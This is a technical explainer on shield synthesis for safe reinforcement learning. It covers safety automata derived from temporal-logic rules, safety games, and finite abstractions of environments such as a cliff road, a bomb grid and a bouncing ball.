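# Shield synthesis as a safety game over an abstract environment model

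## What a shield does and what it is built from

A shield is a component that restricts or replaces a controller's actions so that the controller never breaks a stated safety rule. The controller is usually a program that learns by trial and error, such as one that steers a drone or a car. Engineers compute the shield before learning starts, from the safety rule and a rough model of the program's environment. The shield blocks any action that would make it impossible to keep guaranteeing the rule, and allows all others. It enforces only this rule, so the program must still learn how to do its task, such as delivering a parcel quickly.

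### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. The environment is everything that responds to those actions. At each time step $t$, the agent receives an observation $s_t$ of the environment's state and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a number, the reward $r_{t+1}$. This loop often repeats for hundreds of thousands of steps.

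The standard model of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which first applied shields to learning agents, defines an MDP as a tuple $(S, s_I, A, P, R)$. Here $S$ is a finite set of states, $s_I$ is the initial state, and $A$ is a finite set of actions. The function $P$ gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and action, and $R$ gives the reward for each transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

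The agent does not know $P$ when it starts. It looks for a policy, a rule that assigns actions to states, with the highest expected return. The return is the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. To find a good policy, the agent has to explore by trying actions whose effects it cannot yet predict. Later it can exploit what it has learned by choosing the actions that have worked best.

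### Why a penalty does not keep the agent safe

A large negative reward for crashing comes too late to prevent crashes during exploration, since the agent ordinarily learns about the penalty by crashing. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017), a paper on robot learning, notes that penalty methods in general guarantee the safety constraint only at convergence, while a robot can do damage with any unsafe action before then.

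Unsafe behaviour can also continue after exploration ends, because an agent that maximises expected return will accept a small chance of disaster for a faster route. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a 10-step path along a cliff, with a 2% chance of falling, or by a 20-step path with no risk of falling. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, a fall carries a penalty of 1, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$. The long path has a value of $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. The short one has a value of at least $0.98 \times 0.99^{10} - 0.02 \approx 0.87$, so the optimal policy takes the cliff path and falls about once in fifty trips. A penalty of 5 would make the long path optimal, but the designer must already know the odds and the path lengths to choose that number.

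Something similar happens in experiments. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone in a grid of buildings where wind could push it off course with a probability of 5%. Without a shield, it settled on the shortest and narrowest path, at a relatively high risk of hitting a building. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) built a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, where the agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. Their unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In a driving simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, the unshielded car earned more and more reward but was still hitting walls at the end of the run, although it was penalized for every crash. The last two agents were still training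 and taking some exploratory actions, so part of the damage may come from exploration rather than the underlying policy, though either could cause harm with a real robot.

Penalties do sometimes work. In another demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, where a second drone tried to collide with the first, the unshielded agent learned to avoid it and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but only after many collisions. The shielded agent had no collisions and converged much faster.

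*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal controller safe, and that larger penalties do no harm to optimality. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and an upper bound $T_f$ on the time between the moment failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself. The required penalty grows with $1/\gamma^{T_f}$, because a penalty $T$ steps away is discounted by a factor of $\gamma^T$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 100 for a crash 50 steps ahead weighs about 0.5. A short-sighted agent in a system that fails slowly therefore needs a very large penalty, and the designer often cannot compute the minimum. The theorem covers only optimal controllers, not the agent's behavior while it is still learning. In practice, a very large penalty can also hinder learning. When Alshiekh and colleagues gave an unshielded grid-world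 robot large penalties for unsafe actions, it did not reach the maximum reward that the other versions did.

### The car and the cliff

A shield blocks bad actions and leaves the reward unchanged. It is not always obvious which actions are bad. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a cliff. To keep the car from going over, something has to slow it down long before it reaches the edge, when there is nothing abnormal to detect yet.

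Let $v$ be the car's speed in cells per step, and let $d$ be the number of cells left before the edge. At each step the car can brake (speed falls by 1), hold its speed, or accelerate (speed rises by 1), and then it moves as many cells as its new speed. A car that brakes at every step from speed 4 covers $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$ cells before it stops, and from speed $v$ it covers $v(v-1)/2$.

Now compare a shield with a simpler device that looks one step ahead and blocks an action only if the very next state is over the edge. At speed 4 they give these results:

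| Cells left | One-step check allows | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate |
| 10 | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold |
| 6 | brake, hold, accelerate | brake |
| 5 | brake, hold, accelerate | nothing: the car is already lost |

With 5 cells left, even accelerating keeps the car on solid ground for one more step, so the one-step check allows it. The car is then in a state that is not itself a failure but from which every continuation fails. The best the driver can do from there is brake twice and go over on the third step. Massiani and colleagues give the same reason why a controller cannot just avoid failure states one step at a time: it may eventually reach a state where no action satisfies the constraint. A shielded car never reaches the state in the last row of the table, because the shield blocks whichever action would lead there.

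All this planning happens when engineers compute the shield. While the car is driving, the shield only has to look up the answer.

### The two inputs, and what comes out

Every shield of this kind needs a safety rule and a model of the environment. The table uses the rule that the car must not go over the edge and a model of how its speed and distance change with each action.

The model only has to cover what bears on the rule. For example, the model for a shield that keeps a drone from hitting buildings can leave out the air temperature and the address on the parcel. The classic construction also needs only the possible transitions, not their probabilities. But the model must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do. A conservative finite model can stand in for an environment that has infinitely many states or that engineers know only approximately.

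What the shield sees of the environment is a label. An observer function $f: S \to L$ maps each state in $S$ to a label in a set $L$, and the label keeps the part of the state that matters for safety. For the car on the cliff road the state might include fuel, passengers and destination, while the label is just the pair $(v, d)$. As the agent acts, the environment passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ under actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \ldots$, and the run leaves behind a trace, the sequence

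$$(f(s_0), a_0)\,(f(s_1), a_1)\,(f(s_2), a_2) \ldots$$

The safety rule specifies which traces are acceptable, and the model specifies which traces can occur. The shield therefore cannot prevent a hazard that $f$ leaves out of the label and that nothing earlier in the trace indicates.

Labels can be very crude. In the driving simulation of Alshiekh and colleagues, a state consisted of the car's coordinates in an area of 480 by 480 pixels and the sine and cosine of its heading, but the label recorded only on which side of the car a wall lay within 60 pixels. Synthesis with these labels took two seconds. The shield and the agent can also receive different inputs. When the same researchers shielded an agent that played the submarine game *Seaquest*, the agent received images of the screen, while the shield received depth, oxygen and the number of divers on board directly from the simulator.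 In Pranger and Könighofer's software library, which connects shields to standard learning tools, users write the equivalent of $f$ themselves as a short Python function. On a real robot, that function would include cameras and the software that interprets their images. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

The construction produces a finite-state machine. At each step, the machine reads the current label and uses it, along with an internal state that serves as memory, to return the set of safe actions. In a variant, it checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it with another if it is unsafe. The cliff-road shield needs no memory, because speed and distance determine which actions are safe. But Alshiekh and colleagues also used a grid-world robot that must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive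 steps. The label "on a bomb" does not determine whether the robot may wait, so the shield must count how many consecutive steps the robot has been there.

The model is the harder of the two inputs to obtain. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for one the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because, if the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment, the shield needs information about which actions are unsafe in which states. This requirement fits poorly with reinforcement learning, which is usually valued for working without a model. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) try to relax it in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method still needs a model, but it estimates the transition probabilities while the agent explores and recomputes the shield as the estimate improves. The early shields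 may be overcautious, and a shield of this type limits the probability of a violation instead of excluding it.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a machine that only forbids actions predates its use in machine learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems such as production lines that jump from state to state as events occur. A supervisor watches the events and can disable those that are controllable, but it cannot prevent the others. Disabling every controllable event would often satisfy a specification without letting the system do anything useful, so the goal is to find the supervisor that forbids as little as possible. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that early responses ranged from indifference to hostility. One anonymous reviewer held that finite automata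 had no place in control engineering, and the 1987 paper was accepted only by the third journal.

The term "shield" comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small corrective circuit to chip designs too complex to verify, so that a few critical properties would hold even if the design was faulty. Two of those researchers joined Alshiekh and others to adapt the idea to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, posted as a preprint in August 2017 and published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018. They added a model of the environment as an input, which lets the shield foresee violations. In November 2025, Könighofer, Bloem and three other researchers reviewed the method in *Communications of the ACM*. They describe shielding as a form of supervisory control, in which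 the shield is the high-level controller that disables some of the learner's actions.

### The construction in four steps

1. Translate the safety rule into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the trace and enters an error state once the rule is broken beyond repair.
2. Build an abstraction, a finite model that allows every sequence of labels the real environment can produce in response to the agent's actions.
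3. Combine the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the agent and the environment, and compute the winning region, the set of game states from which the agent can stay safe forever whatever the environment does.
4. Turn the winning region into a shield that allows, in each of its states, exactly those actions that keep the game inside the region.

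## Turning a temporal-logic safety rule into an automaton

A safety rule usually starts as a sentence, such as "the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps". Engineers write this sentence as a temporal-logic formula, which a program can then translate into a safety automaton.

### Bad prefixes

Let $\Sigma$ be the set of all pairs of a label and an action. A trace is an infinite sequence over $\Sigma$, and a rule is the set $\mathcal{L}$ of traces it permits. Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define a bad prefix as a finite sequence $x$ such that $x \cdot y \notin \mathcal{L}$ for every infinite continuation $y$. The rule is a safety property if every trace outside $\mathcal{L}$ has a bad prefix, which means that every violation becomes irreparable after finitely many steps.

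A simple safety property is that all the digits in a sequence of 0s and 1s must be the same. Any sequence that breaks this rule contains 01 or 10, and the prefix that ends there is bad. "The robot eventually reaches its goal" is a liveness property, not a safety property, because the robot may still arrive however long it has wandered, so no finite trace is bad.

The continuations $y$ in the definition include sequences that no physical system could produce. A car at speed 4 with 5 cells left before the cliff is certain to go over, but its trace is not yet a bad prefix, because in some continuation the car stops completely at the next step. The car's braking limits are part of the abstraction, not the rule.

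The simplest safety properties are invariants, which restrict each step on its own, so an automaton for one needs only a safe state and an error state. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level must never fall below 1 litre. A single reading of the level shows whether the rule is broken. They contrast it with the rule that a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Whether a closed valve breaks this rule depends on when it last opened, so the automaton needs more states to keep track of this.

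### Writing the rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, adds operators for time to "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$) and "not" ($\neg$). A formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step.

| Operator | True at a step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $X\varphi$ (next) | $\varphi$ holds at the next step | $X\,\mathit{closed}$: the valve is closed at the next step |
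| $G\varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step | $G(\mathit{level} \geq 1)$: the level never falls below 1 |
| $F\varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step | $F\,\mathit{goal}$: the robot reaches its goal |
| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ (until) | $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that | $\mathit{off}\;U\,\mathit{full}$: the tank does fill up, and the heater is off until it has |

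Operators can be nested. Alshiekh and colleagues write half of their valve rule as

$$G\big((\mathit{open} \land X\,\mathit{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\mathit{close} \land XXX\,\mathit{close})\big).$$

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two more steps, which makes three in all. The other half of the rule is the same with "open" and "close" exchanged.

Both $F$ and $U$ require something to happen eventually, and no finite trace can show that it never will. The operator $R$ ("release") has no such requirement, since $\varphi\,R\,\psi$ means that $\psi$ holds up to and including the first step at which $\varphi$ holds, and forever if $\varphi$ never does. Engineers can therefore test a formula by its syntax. They first push every negation inwards until it stands directly in front of a basic proposition, so that $\neg F p$ becomes $G \neg p$ and $\neg(\varphi\,U\,\psi)$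 becomes $\neg\varphi\,R\,\neg\psi$. If the only temporal operators left are $X$, $G$ and $R$, the formula expresses a safety property. Sistla proved this in 1994, and Kupferman and Vardi call such formulas syntactically safe. The valve rule passes this test, because its implication is shorthand for $\neg \mathit{open} \lor X \neg \mathit{close} \lor (XX\,\mathit{close} \land XXX\,\mathit{close})$.

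Staying inside this fragment loses no expressive power, because every safety property expressible in LTL has a syntactically safe formula. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2023) give a self-contained proof in *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages*. Chang and colleagues had sketched a proof in 1992, but it was so little known that some researchers still presented the question as open in 2021. Every LTL safety property can also be written as $G\alpha$, where $\alpha$ refers only to the present and the past. This form resembles a safety automaton, which checks at each step a condition on what has happened so far.

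### Testing an arbitrary formula

A formula outside the fragment may still express a safety property. The general test uses a Büchi automaton, a finite machine for infinite sequences, which accepts a trace if it has a run that visits accepting states infinitely often. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible moves on the same input, and one successful run is enough for it to accept. Kupferman and Vardi describe the test, which is essentially Sistla's, as follows:

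1. Build a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for the formula.
2. Delete every state from which the automaton accepts nothing, and make all the remaining states accepting.
3. Check whether every trace that the modified automaton accepts satisfies the formula.

The modified automaton accepts exactly the traces that have no bad prefix. If one of these traces violates the formula, the formula does not express a safety property, because every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix. For example, the automaton for $F\,\mathit{goal}$ has one state for waiting and one for having arrived. Step 2 makes the waiting state accepting, so the automaton now accepts the trace of a robot that waits forever, although that trace violates the formula.

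The problem is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the formula, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

### From formula to automaton

The translation has four steps.

1. **Formula to nondeterministic automaton.** Each state is a set of obligations that the rest of the trace must meet. To satisfy $G\varphi$, the automaton checks $\varphi$ now and carries $G\varphi$ over to the next step. An obligation $X\varphi$ turns into $\varphi$ one step later. An "or" offers a choice between obligations, which makes the automaton nondeterministic.
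2. **Pruning.** Delete every state from which the automaton accepts no infinite trace.
3. **Determinization.** Build a new automaton whose states are sets of old states. After any finite trace, the new automaton is in the set $S$ of all states the old one could be in. On input $\sigma$ it moves to $\delta'(S, \sigma) = \bigcup_{s \in S} \delta(s, \sigma)$, where $\delta$ gives the old moves. This is the subset construction.
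4. **Error state.** The empty set is the error state. The automaton reaches it when no run of the old automaton has survived, which happens exactly on the bad prefixes. It never leaves again, because every extension of a bad prefix is bad. All other sets are safe, and sets that behave alike can be merged.

The pruning helps the automaton detect violations promptly. Kupferman and Vardi give the formula $G(p \lor (Xq \land X\neg q))$, which is equivalent to $Gp$ because $q$ cannot be both true and false at the next step. An automaton that only passed obligations along would detect the contradiction one step after $p$ failed. Pruning removes the state that contains both $q$ and $\neg q$, so the automaton detects the violation as soon as $p$ is false.

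Nondeterministic Büchi automata are hard to determinize in general, but the subset construction is enough for a safety rule because its bad prefixes are finite.

### The bomb rule in full

Let $b$ stand for "the robot is on a bomb". The bomb rule of Alshiekh and colleagues becomes

$$G(\neg b \lor X \neg b \lor XX \neg b).$$

The formula requires the robot to be off the bombs at least once in any three consecutive steps. The step on which the robot arrives at a bomb counts as the first of the two allowed in a row, and moving straight to a neighbouring bomb does not restart the count. The rule's English wording leaves both points open. The formula is syntactically safe because its only temporal operators are $G$ and $X$.

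Besides the permanent obligation $G(\ldots)$, the automaton from step 1 has to track at most two temporary obligations, which gives four states. "This step" means the step whose label the automaton reads next. The rule does not depend on the actions.

| State | Temporary obligation | On $b$ | On $\neg b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | none | $B$ or $C$ | $A$ |
| $B$ | off the bombs at this step | no move | $A$ |
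| $C$ | off the bombs at the step after this one | $B$ or $D$ | $B$ |
| $D$ | off the bombs at both steps | no move | $B$ |

From $A$, reading $b$ rules out the first option in the formula, so the automaton moves either to $B$, which requires $\neg b$ one step later, or to $C$, which requires it two steps later. Every state accepts some trace, such as one in which the robot never touches a bomb again, so pruning deletes nothing.

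The subset construction starts from $\{A\}$. Reading $b$ leads to $\{B, C\}$. A second $b$ kills the run in $B$ and sends $C$ to $\{B, D\}$. A third kills both remaining runs and leaves the empty set. Reading $\neg b$ from $\{B, C\}$ or $\{B, D\}$ leads to $\{A, B\}$, which has the same successors as $\{A\}$ and can be merged with it. The finished automaton has three safe states and an error state:

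| State | Sets | Steps in a row on a bomb | On $b$ | On $\neg b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | $\{A\}$, $\{A, B\}$ | 0 | $q_1$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$ | $\{B, C\}$ | 1 | $q_2$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_2$ | $\{B, D\}$ | 2 | $q_{err}$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_{err}$ | $\emptyset$ | rule broken | $q_{err}$ | $q_{err}$ |

Suppose the robot crosses a bomb in two steps, leaves, and then stays on another bomb for three:

$$q_0 \xrightarrow{\neg b} q_0 \xrightarrow{b} q_1 \xrightarrow{b} q_2 \xrightarrow{\neg b} q_0 \xrightarrow{b} q_1 \xrightarrow{b} q_2 \xrightarrow{b} q_{err}$$

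All seven labels together form a bad prefix, but the first six do not, because a robot that steps off the bomb at the seventh step can still satisfy the rule. Whether a robot in $q_2$ can get off the bomb in time depends on the walls and other agents around it, which the automaton does not represent.

### Why the automaton must be deterministic

A nondeterministic automaton accepts a trace if some run succeeds, and which run succeeds may depend on much later inputs. This is not a problem when the whole trace is already fixed, but in a game the players are still producing the trace, and their moves so far must determine each position.

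A nondeterministic automaton for the rule that all digits must be the same can have two start states, one that accepts only 0s and one that accepts only 1s. If the environment picks a digit at the first step and has to repeat it forever, every play satisfies the rule, so the agent cannot lose. But if each game position had to contain a single state of this automaton, one of the players would need to choose a start state before the first digit arrived. If the agent chose the state for 0s, the environment could pick 1, and the automaton would get stuck on a trace that satisfies the rule. Letting the environment choose the start state would not help, because it could create the same mismatch. The subset construction avoids the problem by starting in both states and dropping one when the first digit arrives.

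The finished shield also needs determinism while it runs, since it has to know its current state to look up which actions are safe.

### What determinism costs

A nondeterministic automaton with $n$ states has $2^n$ sets of states. Kupferman and Vardi prove that the automaton for the bad prefixes needs $2^{\Theta(n)}$ states in the worst case, so this exponential growth is unavoidable. For an LTL formula of length $n$, the nondeterministic automaton can already be exponential in $n$, and the two steps together give at most $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states. Their lower bound is $2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}}$, so some rules cause doubly exponential growth.

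Roughly, the rule behind the lower bound applies to a system that writes $m$-bit codes into a log. If a marker appears, the system must then write a code that is not yet in the log. When the marker appears, the automaton's state must record which of the $2^m$ possible codes the log contains, and there are $2^{2^m}$ possible sets of codes. That is 256 sets for $m = 3$ and more than four billion for $m = 5$, yet the length of the formula grows only with $m^2$.

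Part of this size comes from requiring the automaton to detect every bad prefix. If the log already contains all $2^m$ codes when the marker appears, the trace is already bad, one code before a simple check would detect it. Kupferman and Lampert show in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties* that a nondeterministic automaton of only exponential size can detect at least one bad prefix of every trace that violates the rule. That is enough for checking a finished design. Late detection would not hurt a shield either, because solving the game already finds inevitable errors before they occur. But the game needs a deterministic automaton, and determinizing the smaller one can make its size doubly exponential.

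Typical shield rules stay far below these bounds. If the robot may stay on a bomb for $m$ steps instead of two, the automaton has $m + 1$ safe states. For the valve rule, the automaton tracks little more than the current setting and whether it has lasted one, two, or at least three steps. Combining several rules is often a bigger concern, since the combined automaton can have as many states as the product of the individual automata's state counts.

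### Rules about speed, acceleration and jerk

The cliff-road shield needed no memory because its label included the car's speed. If the label contained only the position, the shield would have to work out the speed from the previous position. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, study rules of this type systematically. For positions $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ and a time step $\Delta\tau$, they define discrete derivatives by

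$$\partial^0_t = s_t, \qquad \partial^k_t = \frac{\partial^{k-1}_t - \partial^{k-1}_{t-1}}{\Delta\tau}.$$

With $\Delta\tau = 1$, speed is $s_t - s_{t-1}$ and acceleration is $s_t - 2s_{t-1} + s_{t-2}$. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is $s_t - 3s_{t-1} + 3s_{t-2} - s_{t-3}$. A rule has order $k$ if its highest derivative is the $k$-th, so a jerk limit has order 3.

An order-$k$ rule can depend only on the last $k+1$ states, as the formulas show. Cano and colleagues prove the converse, that any condition on $k+1$ consecutive states is an order-$k$ rule. The derivatives determine the earlier positions. For example, if a car is at 7 and its speed is 2, it was at 5 one step ago. A formula can therefore single out any sequence of $k+1$ states by fixing its derivatives, and since there are finitely many such sequences, it can describe any set of them. The bomb rule is an order-2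 rule because it concerns three consecutive states, even though it has nothing to do with acceleration. The rule "after the alarm, the door stays shut" has no finite order because the alarm may have occurred any number of steps ago, but a safety automaton with two safe states can enforce it.

Cano and colleagues show that the game can enforce an order-$k$ rule using histories of $k$ states rather than the more obvious $k+1$, because the candidate next state completes the sequence that the rule applies to. Their algorithm takes time $O(|S|^{k+1} \cdot |A|)$ for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. If each state has at most $B$ possible successors and at most $B$ predecessors, the algorithm can skip impossible histories and takes only $O(|S| \cdot B^k \cdot |A|)$. This is much faster for a vehicle that can move only a few cells per step.

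For every $k \geq 2$, some rule of order $k$ requires the shield to store the last $k$ states. In the proof, the environment reveals a bit, the play passes through a corridor of $k-1$ cells, and the agent must then announce the bit. When $k = 3$, the last three states at the end of the corridor are the bit and the two cells, so a shield that stores three states can allow only the right answer. A shield that stores two states has only the two cells, which are the same for either bit. It must allow at least one answer, and that answer is wrong for one of the two bits.

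Cano and colleagues evaluate an order-$k$ rule only once $k+1$ states exist, so a single order-2 rule that limits position, speed and acceleration does not restrict the first two positions. Their iterative method avoids this by enforcing each limit as soon as it can be evaluated. It solves the game for position first, then adds speed, then acceleration, and at each level discards histories already lost at the level below.

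They tested the three methods on ten versions of a simulated car on a two-dimensional grid, using a MacBook with an M2 chip and a limit of 60 seconds. These are five of the results:

| Highest derivative limited | Histories of $k+1$ states | Histories of $k$ states | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd (jerk) | 39.7 s, 2,420 MB | 1.92 s, 220 MB | 1.37 s, 219 MB |
| 4th | over 60 s | 48.1 s, 2,465 MB | 19.1 s, 956 MB |
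| 4th | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s, 883 MB |
| 5th | 52.8 s, 4,661 MB | 8.1 s, 789 MB | 2.54 s, 132 MB |
| 5th | 46.5 s, 4,518 MB | 5.44 s, 607 MB | 6.52 s, 614 MB |

Storing one fewer state made synthesis about 4 to 21 times faster in the six versions that the first method could solve. The iterative method helped most when the lower-order limits ruled out many histories, as in both fourth-derivative versions in the table, where they ruled out about 90%. In the last row, these limits ruled out nothing until the final level, and the extra bookkeeping made the method slightly slower. All three methods failed on one version, which had a higher top speed and no early pruning.

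The additional limits also slowed the car down. In simulated runs towards a wall, cars with higher-order shields tended to avoid high speeds and sharp turns, while cars with lower-order shields drove faster and finished sooner.

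## Building a finite abstraction of the environment

The safety automaton represents only the rule. The abstraction is a finite model of how the environment responds to actions, so it includes the walls, the car's brakes and the other drivers.

### The definition

Alshiekh and colleagues write the abstraction as a second automaton, with states $Q_M$, moves $\delta_M$ and a set of safe states $F_M$. It reads the same pairs of labels and actions as the safety automaton. Take any run $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$ that the real process can produce, and feed its trace to the automaton:

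$$q_{i+1} = \delta_M(q_i, (f(s_i), a_i)).$$

The automaton is an abstraction of the process if every such run keeps it inside $F_M$ forever. The word "safe" is a little misleading here, because leaving $F_M$ means that the environment has done something the model rules out, not necessarily that something bad has happened.

One example is a hot-water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second at all times. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres per second with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 litre per second with it closed. The abstraction must allow all of these changes, but it can reject a trace in which the level jumps by 10 litres in a second. It does not have to predict when people will draw hot water.

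An abstraction is sound if it allows every behaviour that the real environment can produce. Any other behaviour it allows is spurious. The definition requires soundness but does not limit spurious behaviour, so an automaton with one safe state that accepts every trace is a sound abstraction of any process. That automaton is useless, however, because it allows a half-full tank to overflow within a second whatever the valve does, so no shield exists.

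### One missing transition

Suppose a delivery robot regularly has to cross a railway line. The model has two states, "clear" and "hit", and the robot can wait or cross. The robot must never be in the state "hit".

| From "clear" | Real crossing | Model without trains | Overcautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, stay clear | possible | possible | possible |
| Wait, get hit | impossible | impossible | possible |
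| Cross, stay clear | possible | possible | possible |
| Cross, get hit | possible | impossible | possible |
| Safe actions | wait | wait, cross | none |

The model without trains is missing only one transition. Perhaps the engineers watched a hundred crossings and saw no train, which happens with a probability of 37% if a train comes at one crossing in a hundred. The shield computed from this model always lets the robot cross, and the chance of a collision over the next hundred crossings is 63%. The synthesis algorithm cannot detect the mistake. In the game used by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins automatically when the environment contradicts the abstraction, because the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the model.

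The overcautious model's extra transition leaves the robot without a safe action, which is a nuisance, but the engineers find out before they deploy the robot. Designers who are unsure whether something can happen should therefore include it in the model.

### Dividing the state space into cells

A vehicle's position and speed are real numbers, so the environment has infinitely many states. To build a finite abstraction, engineers usually divide the range of each variable into intervals and treat each cell of the resulting grid as one abstract state. The observer function $f$ maps each environment state to its cell.

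Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, add a transition from cell $C$ to cell $C'$ under action $a$ by the following rule:

$$C \xrightarrow{a} C' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \text{some } s \in C \text{ can reach some } s' \in C' \text{ in one step under } a.$$

The abstraction includes a transition between two cells if even one pair of points allows it, however unusual that pair is. A cell counts as safe only if every point in it is safe. Both choices err on the side of caution. The grid becomes an automaton in the sense of Alshiekh and colleagues if its state records the last cell and action, and it leaves $F_M$ when no transition from that cell under that action leads to the next cell.

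### The bouncing ball

The running example of Brorholt and colleagues (2023) is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. Its state is its height $p$ in metres and its velocity $v$ in metres per second, with upward velocities positive. In the air, gravity reduces $v$ by 9.81 m/s every second. When the ball hits the ground, it rebounds with between 85% and 97% of its speed. Every 0.1 seconds the player decides whether to hit the ball, which works only if $p \geq 4$. If the ball is falling at less than 4 m/s, a hit increases its downward speed to 4 m/s. The ball is dead and the rule is broken if $p \leq 0.01$ and $|v| \leq 1$.

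On a coarse grid with cells 1 metre high and 1 m/s wide, a dead ball is always in the bottom row, in a cell with $v$ from −1 to 0, 0 to 1 or 1 to 2. All three cells are unsafe, the last only because it contains $v = 1$.

Now take the cell with $6 \leq p < 7$ and $-3 \leq v < -2$, a ball falling slowly at a good height. If the player does not hit it, then 0.1 seconds later

$$p' = p + 0.1v - 0.049, \qquad v' = v - 0.981.$$

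The new height lies between 5.65 and 6.75 and the new velocity between −3.98 and −2.98. These ranges overlap four cells, each of which can be reached from some starting point, so the grid gets four transitions. Two of them keep the velocity between −3 and −2, but only from starting points with $v \geq -2.019$, about 2% of the cell. If the player does hit the ball, its velocity is −4.98 at the next decision and its height lies between 5.55 and 6.55, which adds two transitions.

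Near the ground, the random rebound also affects which cells the ball can reach. A ball at $p = 0.5$ and $v = -8$ lands after 0.06 seconds at 8.6 m/s. At the next decision it is moving upwards at 6.9 to 7.9 m/s, depending on how much speed it lost in the bounce, so this single point can reach two cells.

The grid must also have bounds. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025), which presents a tool for computing such shields, assigns every state outside the chosen bounds to one extra cell, which the ball never leaves once it enters. The user can declare this cell safe or unsafe. If it is unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already very fast, since the hit could push its state outside the bounds. If it is safe, the shield permits more actions, but the model does not cover what happens to the ball outside the bounds.

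### Why nobody can compute the transitions exactly

With two million cells and a handful of actions, a program has to answer millions of questions of the form "can any point of $C$ reach any point of $C'$?". For the ball and the action of not hitting, Brorholt and colleagues (2023) write the question as a formula. Let $F(p, v, t)$ be the height and velocity after $t$ seconds of free flight. The transition exists if, for some $(p, v) \in C$, either $F(p, v, 0.1) \in C'$, or there are a time $t' \leq 0.1$, a landing velocity $v'$ and a factor $\beta$ between 0.85 and 0.97 such that

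$$F(p, v, t') = (0, v') \quad\text{and}\quad F(0, -\beta v', 0.1 - t') \in C'.$$

The second alternative covers a ball that lands at time $t'$ and flies upwards for the rest of the step. Every term in the formula is a polynomial, and an algorithm can decide any such formula over the real numbers, though this may take doubly exponential time.

The ball is an easy case. If the equations of motion contain a sine, the problem becomes undecidable, which means no algorithm answers every instance correctly. Roughly, the sine is zero only at whole multiples of $\pi$, so formulas with sines can express questions about whole numbers, and no algorithm can answer all of those. The problem is also undecidable in general for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches such as the bounce, even when their equations are simple. Their continuous variables can store a computer program's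 memory, so an algorithm that decided which cells they reach could also decide whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do.

Soundness requires only a set that certainly contains all of a cell's successors, with a transition added to every cell the set touches. Brorholt and colleagues computed such sets with the program JuliaReach. On a grid of 3.6 million cells, it took 41 hours to produce a shield for the ball. With a coarser internal time step it took about 24 hours, but the sets were so large that the initial state counted as losing. On a grid of 900,000 cells, they could not establish with JuliaReach that any safe strategy exists. Their own method estimates the transitions from simulations. It took 19 minutes on the larger grid, but it can miss transitions, so soundness is not guaranteed.

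### Carrying a strategy back to the real system

The game produces a strategy for cells, but the agent acts in the real world. Let $H(s)$ be the cell that contains the state $s$. The strategy carries over if two conditions hold for every $s$:

1. Every action that the model offers in $H(s)$ is available in $s$.
2. If action $a$ can lead from $s$ to $s'$, and the model offers $a$ in $H(s)$, then the model has a transition from $H(s)$ to $H(s')$ under $a$.

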